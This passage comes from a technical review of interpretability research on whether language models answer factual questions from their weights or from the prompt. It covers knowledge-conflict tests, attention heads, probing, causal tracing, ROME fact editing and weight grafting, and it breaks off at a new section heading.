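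where p_o is the share of questions on which the model gives the original answer and p_s the share on which it gives the substitute. If a model gives the original answer to 20 questions out of 100, the substitute to 60 and something else to 20, the ratio is 20/80 = 0.25. It ignores the 20 other answers, although these can be common. Even when the substitute was only another name for the same thing, one model gave some other answer at least 15% of the time.

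The ratio rose as models grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues (2022) found in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* that it fell as they supplied more passages containing the substitute. But an original answer doesn't have to come from the weights alone. If a passage describes a childhood beside the Arno, and Rome has replaced Florence as the birthplace, the mention of the river is still a clue that the answer was Florence.

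*Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu et al., 2023) used a single false sentence about a capital, which leaves no such clues. Larger versions of GPT-2 and Pythia, a family of open models, gave the memorised capital more often. Models also did so more often when the country appeared frequently in training text.

In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated the experiment on 31 models, with 47,299 prompts about 218 countries and smaller sets about five other relations. Larger models again relied more on memory. The effect of a country's frequency was clear in only 17 of the 31 models, and it disappeared in Qwen3-32B, the largest. That model may have been trained on so much text that it stored facts about even rarely mentioned countries well, or the word counts used to estimate frequency may not match its training data.

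They also asked the models about the same facts without the false statement. The smaller models almost never named the right author of a book when the prompt contained a false statement, but this doesn't show that the prompt overrode a stored answer, because GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters couldn't name the author without the false statement either. For capitals and official languages, models with at least 1.4 billion parameters got 85% or more right without the false statement, so adding it did create a conflict between the prompt and an answer stored in the weights.

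Changes that add no relevant facts can greatly affect how often a model gives the memorised answer instead of following the prompt. Rewording only the question changed how often Qwen3-14B gave the memorised answer by up to 95 percentage points (the paper's abstract gives a maximum of 80). Inserting a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of answers that followed the prompt from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B, but lowered it by up to 38.8 points in the Ministral-3 family. Training to follow instructions made the Ministral-3 models 41.4 points more likely to give the memorised capital and the Qwen3 models 10 points less likely. Such training is unlikely to have taught one family many capitals and erased them from the other, so most of the difference probably comes from how the models treat prompts.

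Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five recent models on 450 questions. When a false statement came just before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. These rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0% when the conversation already contained the model's own answer and the false statement followed as a new source.

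In this second version, facts about well-known subjects were harder to override. Llama 4 Maverick accepted the false statement for 84.6% of the subjects whose Wikipedia pages had the fewest views and 53.8% of those with the most. In all five models, the odds of accepting the false statement were 31–40% lower for each increase in page views by a factor of about 2.7. This pattern would appear if the models stored well-known facts better, but the obscure questions probably also include some where the model's first answer was a guess.

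Instructions made an even larger difference. The models followed the false statement nearly 100% of the time when told to answer only from the document, but between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model, when told to use their own knowledge.

Jeripity Venkata attributes the disagreement between earlier studies to how their false passages were written. Longpre and colleagues found that models ignored the document about 47% of the time, while Xie and colleagues later found that they accepted fluent counter-evidence about 96% of the time. Replacing one name in a passage can make it contradict itself, and writing the whole passage around the false answer avoids this. The explanation is plausible, but the studies also used different models. Conflict tests are most useful for comparing facts within one model, with the same wording throughout and a closed-book question to check that the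 model had already stored each fact.

### Memory heads and context heads

Each attention layer contains several heads, which have their own weights and can draw on different earlier tokens. Yu and colleagues looked for memory heads, which raise the score of the memorised capital, and for heads that raise the score of the capital in the prompt. When they multiplied the output of one memory head by −0.7, 86% of the answers that had been the memorised capital changed to the one in the prompt.

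Multiplying by a negative number makes the head lower the scores it would normally raise, whereas multiplying by zero would have switched it off. The experiment therefore shows that this head can control the outcome, but not that it contains the facts. One head in GPT-2 small does seem to contain some facts. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gave it the initial vector for a country's name, before any layer had added information, and in some cases the head's own weights turned this vector into capital cities.

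An answer that agrees with a model's memory can still come from the prompt. In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 XL both a true and a false statement about the same fact. The model's answer matched its memory 97.6% of the time. But they traced the information through the network and found that the model had copied this answer from the true statement instead of retrieving it from the subject's name. Its weights seem to have affected which statement it copied. A prompt that already contains the right answer therefore can't show whether the model recalled it from its weights.

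Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* that a component can contribute to both recall and reading the context. According to Fouilhé and colleagues' summary of the work, heads can switch roles after a slight change in the degree of conflict, and the effects of changing several heads don't simply add up. Activity in a known memory head on a new prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model is recalling something.

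### Predicting the source of an answer

In *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to predict whether a model would answer from its weights or from the prompt. They first recorded each model's closed-book answer, true or not. They then added a contradicting statement to the prompt, using an answer to which the model assigned very low probability, and labelled each response by the source it matched.

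The classifier read the model's internal activity at different tokens. It was most accurate at the words expressing the relation in the question, such as "is the founder of", where it was right about 80% of the time from the middle layers on, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers tested it on types of relation that it had not seen in training, and no subject or answer appeared in both the training and test sets, so it can't have succeeded by memorising particular facts.

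As a control, they trained classifiers on the first token of the prompt, which comes before the false statement and so can't reflect the conflict. These classifiers did no better than chance, except in Pythia-1.4B, where they did slightly better. The control is also meant to show that the outcome can't be predicted from the subject alone, but it is weaker evidence for this because the first token is often only part of a name. A classifier trained on later tokens could have detected that the subject was familiar to the model and predicted from this that the model would answer from its weights.

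The labels also depend only on which answer the model gave. The classifier predicts the outcome of a conflict, and it is wrong about one time in five. We can't assume it would work on ordinary questions, where the two sources agree or the prompt contains no answer.

### Where the model reads an in-context fact

Patching tests the source of an answer more directly. The researcher runs a model on two prompts, copies a hidden state from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes. In *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, Jumle (2026) used prompts such as "My dog's name is Pepper. What's my dog's name?" and the same text with "Rocky" in place of "Pepper". A model can't have stored the name of an imaginary user's dog, so it has to read the answer from the prompt.

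Let d be the score for "Pepper" minus the score for "Rocky". Jumle copied a hidden state from the Pepper run into the Rocky run and measured

share recovered = (d_patched − d_Rocky) / (d_Pepper − d_Rocky).

Suppose d is 6 in the Pepper run and −6 in the Rocky run. The fraction of the difference recovered is then 1.00 for a patch that brings d to 6 and 0 for one that leaves it at −6.

Patching the position where the prompt gave the name recovered 1.00 until the last layers, while patching the word "dog" in the question recovered 0.00 at every layer. In one of the models, Jumle also stopped the answer from attending to these positions. Blocking "dog" had no effect. Blocking the name had an effect only in the last layers, where it removed 59% of the benefit of having the fact in the prompt. The rest apparently arrived through other tokens. So the model read the name from the prompt late in the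 network.

When models recall stored facts, by contrast, they add information about a subject at the tokens of its name, a process called subject enrichment. One possible test is therefore to replace the hidden state at the subject's name, which should change a recalled answer but not one read from elsewhere in the prompt. Jumle tested only answers read from the prompt, using seven facts and two models of about 2 billion parameters or fewer. The result might also differ for a named person about whom the model has stored other facts, because "dog" is a common noun.

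A second experiment reached a similar conclusion with hybrid models, which combine attention and recurrent layers. Attention caches separate vectors for every token, while recurrent layers compress everything read so far into a state of fixed size. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) used two prompts, each with its own small dictionary and an instruction to answer in a particular language. It then combined the attention cache from one prompt with the recurrent state from the other and asked a question. In at least 99% of cases, the answer had the value from the first prompt's dictionary and was in the language the second prompt requested. The weights were the same throughout, so the different values must have come from the cache.

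### Damaging recall and reading separately

If recall and reading depend on different parts of a model, damage to one part should harm recall more than reading, and damage to another should do the reverse. Neuropsychologists use the same reasoning with brain injuries and call this two-way pattern a double dissociation. Finding only damage that harms recall more than reading is weaker evidence for separate parts, because recall might just be more fragile.

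Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, chose which weights to damage by measuring curvature. Curvature is high in a direction if a small change to the weights in that direction makes the model's predictions much worse. They estimated curvature over about 20 million tokens of text. Directions that many inputs use have high average curvature, while a direction that matters for only one memorised passage looks nearly flat because most of the text doesn't use it.

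Researchers removed the flattest directions from the MLPs in three layers of OLMo 2 7B, keeping 60% of the total curvature. They had chosen these settings to stop the model from reciting memorised passages, not to affect its performance on factual questions. The edited model kept 74–86% of its original score on closed-book questions and 93–99% on questions that came with a source. They also tested BalancedSubnet, an existing method that disables individual weights to suppress a chosen set of memorised passages.

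| Test | Original model | Flat directions removed | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, closed-book | 78.0% | 64.8% | 76.6% |
| TriviaQA with the Wikipedia page | 76.0% | 72.0% | 70.8% |
| PopQA, closed-book | 80.7% | 59.8% | 77.9% |
| GSM8K, arithmetic word problems | 67.5% | 44.7% | 61.0% |

TriviaQA gives the best comparison because it was tested with and without the page. Removing the flat directions lowered the score by 13.2 points without the page and by 4 points with it. The original model could answer 78% of the questions without a page, so some of the 4-point drop may also be lost recall. If so, the contrast between recall and reading is even larger.

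The edit damaged arithmetic even more than recall of facts. In one problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The edit also affected some facts much more than others. Accuracy on the chief executives of companies, one of the rarer relations in training text, fell by 78% of its original value, while accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, hardly changed. The flat directions seem to hold many specialised patterns, including uncommon facts, rather than facts alone.

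BalancedSubnet had the opposite effect on TriviaQA, lowering the score by 1.4 points without the Wikipedia page and 5.2 points with it. The method made the model write nonsense after memorised text, and occasionally after ordinary text. A long Wikipedia page might trigger the same response, so the larger drop isn't clean evidence that the method damaged the model's ability to read the context.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has built a model with a component called Engram that researchers can switch off. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes Engram as a set of large tables of vectors learned in training. The model uses the last two or three tokens to look up vectors in the tables, and a gate controls how much of the result to add to the hidden state. The tables are part of the weights, since their contents are the same for every prompt.

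When Cheng and colleagues switched off the Engram tables in a 27-billion-parameter model, it kept 29–44% of its performance on factual benchmarks, with TriviaQA the lowest, and 81–93% on reading comprehension. They conclude that Engram is the model's main store of factual knowledge. They warn that because the model was trained with the tables, removing them could disrupt it in other ways. They therefore concentrated on these two kinds of task, where the effects were clearest.

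The result shows that the model needs the tables to recall facts, but not that the facts are stored in them. The tables respond strongly to phrases such as "Princess of Wales", and Cheng and colleagues argue that this means the early layers don't have to piece such names together. Without the tables, the model might fail to recognise a subject and so fail to retrieve facts stored in other layers. This problem would affect reading questions less, because the model can match words in the question to words in the passage.

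An earlier experiment tested the opposite kind of damage, which neither of these did. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asked the model about it. They looked for attention heads that attended to a word in that sentence as the model copied it into its answer. Only about 3–6% of heads did this at least a tenth of the time, and the researchers call these *retrieval heads*.

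Disabling retrieval heads in Mistral-7B-Instruct lowered scores on questions about supplied news articles by 9.2% and 23.1% in two tests. The articles were recent, so the model was unlikely to have stored the answers. Disabling other heads at random made no significant difference. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, disabling the retrieval heads had little effect when the model answered directly. It lowered scores when the model reasoned in writing first, as we would expect, because the model then has to read back what it has written.

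So the dissociation runs in both directions, but the evidence comes from different models and tests. MMLU also measures reasoning, not only recall. A stronger experiment would damage each part of one model in turn and ask the same questions with and without a source. It would also include facts too recent for the model to have stored, so that correct answers with the source would have to come from reading it.

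### When examples only show which question is meant

Recall and reading are hardest to tell apart when the prompt contains examples. The pairs in a zero-prompt estimator, such as "France Paris, Italy Rome", only show the model which stored fact about Spain to recall. But a model has to learn from the prompt that the capital of the invented country Qatlan is Ombry. People call both in-context learning, although only the Qatlan prompt gives the model a new fact.

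Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning*, used invented words to isolate reading from the context. Four models answered every question about these words correctly when the prompt contained 50 examples that gave the facts. When the researchers removed the examples from the prompt and briefly trained the weights on them instead, accuracy was 0–0.7% after two training steps and 2–5% after 20. Weights can store facts, as Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies showed, but the models in that study had seen each fact hundreds of times. A perfect score on facts in the prompt therefore doesn't show that a model has stored them in its weights.

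Two types of attention head seem to reflect the difference between recalling a fact from the weights and reading it from the prompt. Induction heads copy from earlier in the text, while function-vector heads produce a vector that represents the task shown in the prompt's examples, such as naming a country's capital. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) found that the two types are mostly separate heads, and that function-vector heads matter more than induction heads for learning from a few examples.

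How much induction heads matter depends on whether the prompt contains an answer to copy. In *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, a 2025 analysis of several models, disabling induction heads normally did more harm than disabling another type of head. When none of the examples had the same answer as the question, disabling the other type did more harm.

Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, tested whether a model can do a task when given a signal of the task instead of examples. For tasks such as naming capitals, they averaged the output of function-vector heads over many prompts and added it to a prompt that contained only the question. This clearly improved the accuracy of hybrid models but did little for Mamba2, a model without attention. An average over many countries can signal that the task is to name a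 capital, but the capital of the country in the question has to come from the weights.

A tester who can't look inside the model can change the examples:

| Examples | Question | Result expected from recall | Result expected from reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| True pairs: France–Paris, Italy–Rome | Spain | Madrid | No answer to copy |
| Shuffled pairs: France–Rome, Italy–Paris | Spain | Madrid, perhaps less often | No answer to copy |
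| Invented pairs, including Qatlan–Ombry | Qatlan | No stored answer | Ombry |
| Invented pairs, not including Qatlan | Qatlan | No stored answer | No answer to copy |
| Continents swapped: France–Asia, Japan–Europe | Spain | Europe | Asia, if the model also knows where Spain is |

The fourth row controls for guessing. If the model scores above chance on it, the names or the examples contain clues to the answer. In the last row, answering "Asia" requires both sources, because the model has to recall that Spain is in Europe and apply a rule it can only have learned from the prompt.

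Shuffling can make a model look worse at recall than it is. Wang and colleagues varied the share of correct examples and found that adding examples helped only when most were correct. When none or a quarter were correct, adding examples made the results worse. A model may answer wrongly because it is imitating the wrong pairs, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show that it had been learning facts from the true pairs. But if it still answers "Madrid" after shuffled pairs, that is strong evidence of recall.

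Wang and colleagues also swapped labels consistently, as in the last row, but only for tasks such as classifying hate speech. All seven models learned to use the new labels at least to some extent. The study did not include the same swap for stored facts, where the model would have to override a specific answer stored in its weights.

Which part of the answer the tester scores also matters. Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, trained small models on sequences of numbers whose labels changed with every example, so the weights couldn't store what a label meant. The models used one mechanism for the first item after a label and another for the items that followed, where the previous item was also a clue. Similarly, when the answer is a long name, the first token is the best test of recall, because the model may be able to infer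 the rest from it.

The signs in the next table vary in reliability, and some apply to a type of task rather than to a single answer.

| Sign | Points to | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives the right answer although the prompt states a false one | Recall | High if the answer is hard to guess and the rest of the prompt gives no clue |
| The model repeats a false answer from the prompt | Reading | High for that answer, but no evidence that the true fact is missing |
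| The model gives the right answer after true or shuffled pairs that don't contain it | Recall | High if the possible answers are too many to guess |
| The model answers correctly about invented pairs in the prompt | Reading | Very high, since it can't have stored them |
| Patching the place where the prompt states the answer changes the output | Reading | High in the cases tested, which were few and used small models |
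| A classifier predicts that the model will follow its memory | Recall | Moderate: about 80% accurate, and tested only on conflicts |
| Damage harms closed-book answers more than answers with a source | Partly separate weights for recall and reading | Moderate for a type of task, low for a single answer |
| A known memory head is active | Recall | Low, because heads can change roles |

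## Which parts of the network carry a stored fact

Damaging one set of weights can harm a model's ability to recall facts more than its ability to read them from the prompt, but a drop in accuracy over many questions doesn't show how the model produces any one answer. To find that out, researchers follow single facts through a forward pass, looking for the hidden states that contain the answer and the layers that put it there.

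### Keys and values in the MLPs

MLPs, also known as feed-forward layers, hold about two-thirds of a transformer's weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that an MLP does almost the same calculation as a key-value memory, which compares an input with a list of keys and returns a mixture of the values attached to them. Leaving out some constants, the calculation is

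MLP(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V,

where x is the hidden state, each row of K is a key, and the same row of V is its value. The product x·Kᵀ gives a score for how well x matches each key, and f typically sets negative scores to zero. If x matches the first key with a score of 2, the second with 0.5 and no others, the output is twice the first value plus half the second. The model adds this output to the hidden state.

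Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model to see what the keys respond to. For each key, they collected the 25 pieces of training text that matched it best, and graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every key. In the lower layers, the patterns were mostly about wording, such as text ending in "substitutes". In the upper layers, they were more often about topics, such as television shows. The researchers also treated each key's value as a prediction of the next word. In the upper layers, the word the value ranked highest was the one that actually followed the key's best-matching text up to 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% for a random word.

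These keys and values mostly represent patterns in text rather than facts such as (France, capital, Paris). Each layer also combines many of them at once. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 keys in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word was not the top word of any single value. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares these pairs with the output of sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break hidden states into meaningful parts. Even if a person can interpret each pair, a fact may be spread over hundreds of them.

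### Restoring one hidden state at a time

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, started from the fact instead of the key. Their method, causal tracing, has three steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save every hidden state.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the initial vectors for "The Space Needle", so that the model loses track of the subject and usually gets the answer wrong.
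3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back the saved hidden state at one token and one layer. Let the model finish, and record the probability of "Seattle".

They repeat the last step for every token and layer. The effect of a hidden state is the probability after restoring it minus the probability in the noisy run. In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the open model GPT-J gives Seattle a probability of 0.923 normally and 0.001 with noise. If restoring one state raised the probability to 0.462, it would recover half of the loss.

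Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. As expected, restoring a state at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer, helped a great deal. Surprisingly, restoring a state in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name also helped, and doing so at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only what the MLPs had added at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

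Only the subject changes between the runs, so a template's bias towards some answer can't explain the recovery. Clues in the subject's name still can, because noise also disrupts a guess based on the name, and restoring the name restores the guess.

The recovery also shows where information is during a run, not which weights supplied it. A hidden state at layer 15 includes whatever the first 14 layers added. Meng and colleagues tried to separate the two by restoring a state while fixing the outputs of the later MLPs at that token to their values from the noisy run. Restoring states in the lowest layers then lost its effect, while restoring states in higher layers kept most of its effect. The middle MLPs therefore seem to do something necessary for recall, rather than just pass on a finished answer.

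### From the subject's name to the answer

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) later studied what happens between the name and the answer. They took prompts that GPT-2 XL and GPT-J complete correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", and blocked the last token from attending to other parts of the prompt for a few layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words in earlier layers lowered it by 35–45%. From these and further experiments, they describe recall in three steps.

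First, the early layers add information about the subject at the last token of its name, whether or not the question will need it. Geva and colleagues converted the hidden state there into a ranking of words. For "Iron Man", the top words in GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 words for a typical subject also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about it. For the average of the name's initial vectors, the share was only about 4%, so most of this information came from later weights. Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs cut the share of related words by about 88%, while doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30%.

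Some related words don't reflect facts about the subject, though. The list for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, contained "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". So a hidden state can hold many general associations along with any facts the model has stored about the subject.

Next, information about the relation passes to the last token. After the model processes "is owned by", the hidden state at that token reflects that the next words should name an owner.

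Finally, the last token attends to the enriched name, and one or more attention layers extract the owner from the other information about the company. In GPT-2 XL, the top word in the output of at least one attention layer matched the model's answer for 68.2% of the questions, compared with 31.3% for at least one MLP layer. Extraction involves selection, because the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's hidden state before attention moved it to the top.

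Some attention heads seem to store facts themselves. Geva and colleagues multiplied a head's weights by the initial vectors for the subject's tokens, without running the rest of the model. In 30.2% of the cases where attention extracted the answer in GPT-2 XL, and 39.3% in GPT-J, some head ranked the answer among its top ten words out of about 50,000. This result counts against the idea that only MLPs hold facts, although searching many heads will produce some accidental matches.

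The questions given to GPT-2 XL seem to be the CounterFact items that *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* later examined, and the model may answer many of them using heuristics. If so, the three steps describe how the model makes good guesses as well as how it recalls facts.

### Several contributions to one answer

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) examined the last of these steps, mostly in Pythia-2.8B, and found that no single component had to produce the right answer on its own. Given "The Colosseum is in the country of", some heads attend to "Colosseum" and raise the scores of things connected with it, such as Rome and Italy. Other heads attend to "country" and raise the scores of many countries, such as Italy and Spain. A third group of heads does both, and MLPs also raise the scores of answers of the right type.

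The model adds these contributions together. Suppose the subject heads add 3 to "Rome" and 2 to "Italy", and the relation heads add 2 to "Italy" and 2 to "Spain". The totals are 4 for "Italy", 3 for "Rome" and 2 for "Spain". The model answers "Italy", although neither group of heads alone scored it above both other words.

The subject heads do much the same thing whatever the question. On the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raises the score of "basketball". The relation heads hardly depend on the subject, and replacing their output with output from other prompts did not make the model worse on average. They would presumably raise the score of "Italy" for an invented monument too. Part of a correct answer's score therefore comes from the same kind of educated guess that the controls on prompts are meant to remove, and only the part that depends on the subject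 is evidence of a stored fact. How much each part usually contributes remains uncertain, because Chughtai and colleagues used a small handwritten set of facts and counted an answer as correct if it was in the model's top ten.

### Rewriting a fact

Tracing involves hidden states, so Meng and colleagues turned to the weights for a more direct test. If a middle MLP stores facts about a subject, it should be possible to change one of those facts by changing that MLP. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second matrix of the MLP as a linear memory W. It needs two vectors:

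- The key k is what the MLP computes at the last token of the subject's name, averaged over several short texts that end with the name.
- The value v is an output that would make the model give the new answer. The researchers find it by adjusting v in small steps, while keeping the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a" about the same.

They then replace W with

W′ = W + (v − Wk)·(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (C⁻¹k)ᵀk.

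The bracket v − Wk is the difference between the new output and the old one. The matrix C records which keys commonly occur in Wikipedia text, and it keeps the edit from changing their outputs more than necessary. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. In the toy memory of capitals, where the codes don't overlap, the formula reduces to adding (Rome − Paris)·Franceᵀ. The France cue then returns Rome, and the Italy cue returns the same answer as before.

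The researchers tested their editing method, ROME, on false statements from CounterFact, a dataset they built for the purpose. After ROME edited GPT-2 XL, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 100% of cases with the original wording and 96.4% with other wordings. For similar subjects that should have kept the old answer, the model still preferred it 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 87.9% on other wordings but only 40.4% on similar subjects. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model credited him with inventing a vaccine, and it still described the physicist Robert Millikan as working in astronomy, as it had before the edit.

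Edits worked best at the last token of the subject's name, and they carried over best to other wordings at layer 18, close to where causal tracing found the largest effect. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the middle-layer MLPs store the facts.

### The dispute over location

Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing and editing agree for individual facts. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and found that, for many of them, the strongest effects were outside layers 4–9, where ROME and its successor usually make their changes. They then edited each fact at nine different layers. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, an edit should work best in a layer where the trace for that fact is strong. The correlation between trace strength and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, and close to zero at most other layers.

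Knowing which layer the researchers had edited explained 94.7% of the variation in success. Adding the traces raised this only to 94.8%.

These statistics are less damaging than they look. Edits at layer 6 achieved 99% of the largest possible increase in the new answer's probability, so their success varied too little for anything to predict it well. Edits also achieved over 96% at every layer tested except the last, which suggests that much of the 94.7% is the difference between the last layer and the others. The stronger objection is that if changing layer 1 or layer 25 works nearly as well as changing layer 6, a successful edit at layer 6 can't show that the fact was stored there.

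One reply is that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well, as Meng and colleagues had already suggested. That would explain why edits succeed throughout the middle of the network, but not why they also succeed near its ends. Another reply is that tracing finds where the old answer is during a run, while an edit needs only a place from which it can impose a new one. To make the two more comparable, Hase and colleagues tried an edit that forces the model to give the true answer despite noise on the subject, as restoring a state does. Tracing results then helped predict whether an edit would succeed, but the choice of layer still predicted it much better. They still consider tracing a reasonable way to learn where information is, but not a guide to where to edit.

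Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, strengthened the objection with a control that most editing studies lack. They studied a general behaviour, truthful answering, in a model with 1,024 attention heads. An earlier study had used probes to find heads that seemed to represent truthfulness, and adjusting 16 of them made the model more truthful. The same simple adjustment worked much less well on 16 random heads, which suggested that the chosen heads were special. But when Wang and Veitch searched for the best adjustment for each set, the random heads did about as well as the chosen ones, and both did about as well as fine-tuning across all the heads. They then tried 24 heads one at a time, and five were each as effective alone.

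Truthfulness may be easier to influence from many parts of the network than a single fact, such as where the Space Needle is, so this result doesn't settle where single facts are stored. But it shows that comparing a method's results with those at random locations in the network is not enough if the method suits some locations better than others.

An edit proves that changing these weights changes the answer, but not that they stored the original fact. Suppose two layers each add 2 to the score of "Seattle", and a third adds nothing. An edit that makes the third layer add 10 to "Paris" will change the answer, even though that layer held no information about the Space Needle. The weights that favoured "Seattle" are untouched. As with Slocum and colleagues' false baking temperature, the model gives the new answer although the edit hasn't replaced the old one.

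Removing a contribution avoids this problem, because it adds no new answer. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) tested this on neurons, meaning the individual match scores inside an MLP. It selected the neurons that contributed most to each of two facts, then used questions that required both facts, such as who chairs the company that makes a certain car. Setting those neurons to zero made Llama-3-8B fail 91.6% of the questions it had answered correctly, compared with 3.7% for the same number of random neurons. The gap was smaller in Llama-2-7B (63.9% versus 25.5%).

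The selected neurons clearly matter for these answers, but comparing them with random neurons is a weak test, because most neurons do little on any given prompt. A stronger test would compare them with neurons that contribute strongly to other facts of the same kind. This would show whether the selected neurons are specific to this company or help to name any chairperson. Like causal tracing, the experiment changes the network's activations during a run without changing its weights.

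### Swapping weights one token at a time

Weight grafting changes a model's weights only at chosen points during a run. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) developed a version called dynamic weight grafting, which compares a model before and after fine-tuning on new facts. Their paper, *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction*, appears at the machine-learning conference ICLR under the title *Dynamic Weight Grafting*.

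Their starting point is a weakness of patching, on which causal tracing also relies. Each layer adds something to the hidden state it receives, so the state after a layer is

h + g(h),

where h is everything that arrived and g(h) is what this layer added. Patching replaces the whole sum. If the answer changes, the layer may have retrieved the fact from its weights, or it may only have passed on a fact that an earlier layer retrieved. Patching can also erase information that later layers need. Grafting instead leaves h as it is and replaces the calculation g with the one that the fine-tuned weights would do. The result is h + g′(h), and any difference comes from the weights just swapped in.

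Researchers can swap the weights at some tokens and not others, because a model can process a prompt one token at a time. At each token, the program loads the fine-tuned weights for any components the researchers chose, runs the model, stores the vectors that later tokens will attend to, and restores the original weights. For example, a prompt can run through the fine-tuned model at an actor's name and through the original model everywhere else.

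Nief and colleagues used small versions of Llama 3, Gemma and Pythia, and also GPT-2 XL. They prepared three datasets, each with 1,000 records of two actors appearing in a film together. The first put real actors in invented films, the second put invented actors in invented films, and the third shuffled the casts of real films. They turned each record into about ten training texts, half in the style of short articles and half mostly questions and answers. The tests included unfinished sentences such as "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with". They counted an answer as correct if its first token was among the model's five most probable next tokens.

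| Where the model uses the fine-tuned weights | Result with invented films and real actors |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | Close to zero |
| First actor's name and last token | Close to the fully fine-tuned model in all four models |
| Everywhere except those two places | Close to zero in all four models |
| Last token only | 53% in Gemma, which scored 100% when fully fine-tuned |
| First actor's name only | 28% in GPT-2 XL |

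The first two rows after "Nowhere" fit the account of Geva and colleagues, in which the model adds information at the name and collects it at the last token. The last two rows show that either step can sometimes work without the other. When only the name passes through the fine-tuned weights, the hidden state there contains the new fact, and the original model can extract it despite never having learned it. When only the last token passes through those weights, the model can still find the co-star, even though the hidden state at the name contains nothing about the new film. Nief and colleagues call the first route *enrichment* and the second *recall*. Results for the other two datasets were similar, even though the actors in one of them were invented.

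A model uses the same weights for every token, so knowing which token position matters does not show which weights matter. To find the weights that matter at the last token, Nief and colleagues trained one model on pairs of actors in a single order. It learned the task but, because of the reversal curse, could not answer the reversed question. They trained a second model on both orders, then moved weights from the second model to the first. In Gemma and Llama, most of the ability to recall the reversed facts came with the MLPs and the matrix that combines the output of the attention heads, mainly in the last quarter of the layers. Moving only the MLPs lowered accuracy by 29% in Gemma compared with moving both. Geva and colleagues had found that attention matters more than MLPs at this stage. Nief and colleagues suggest that the results differ because switching a component off destroys more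 than replacing it with another version does.

This experiment gives better evidence about weights than tracing or editing does. The prompt is the same in every condition, the facts are invented or shuffled, and the original model fails without the new weights, so neither the wording nor prior knowledge can explain success. The experiment also moves weights learned by training on the fact, whereas ROME calculates a change designed to force a particular answer. Finally, it tests everything except the two chosen places, which shows whether the rest of the network could produce the same result. Hase and colleagues found that earlier work lacked this kind of check.

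One reason for caution is that the five-token rule is generous. One example counted as a success even though Gemma gave the right name a probability of 0.8% and "John" 90.1%. The fine-tuned weights might also favour every actor in the training data. Comparing them with the original model doesn't rule this out, although such a bias would rarely put the right actor in the top five. Both single routes were weaker when the researchers fine-tuned more gently and when they used Wikipedia articles about 20 recent films instead of templates, but the pattern for the two places together held in both cases. All four models are small, and Deeb and Roger's work on unlearning suggests that fine-tuned facts may not be typical of stored facts.

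### When a fact appears during a run

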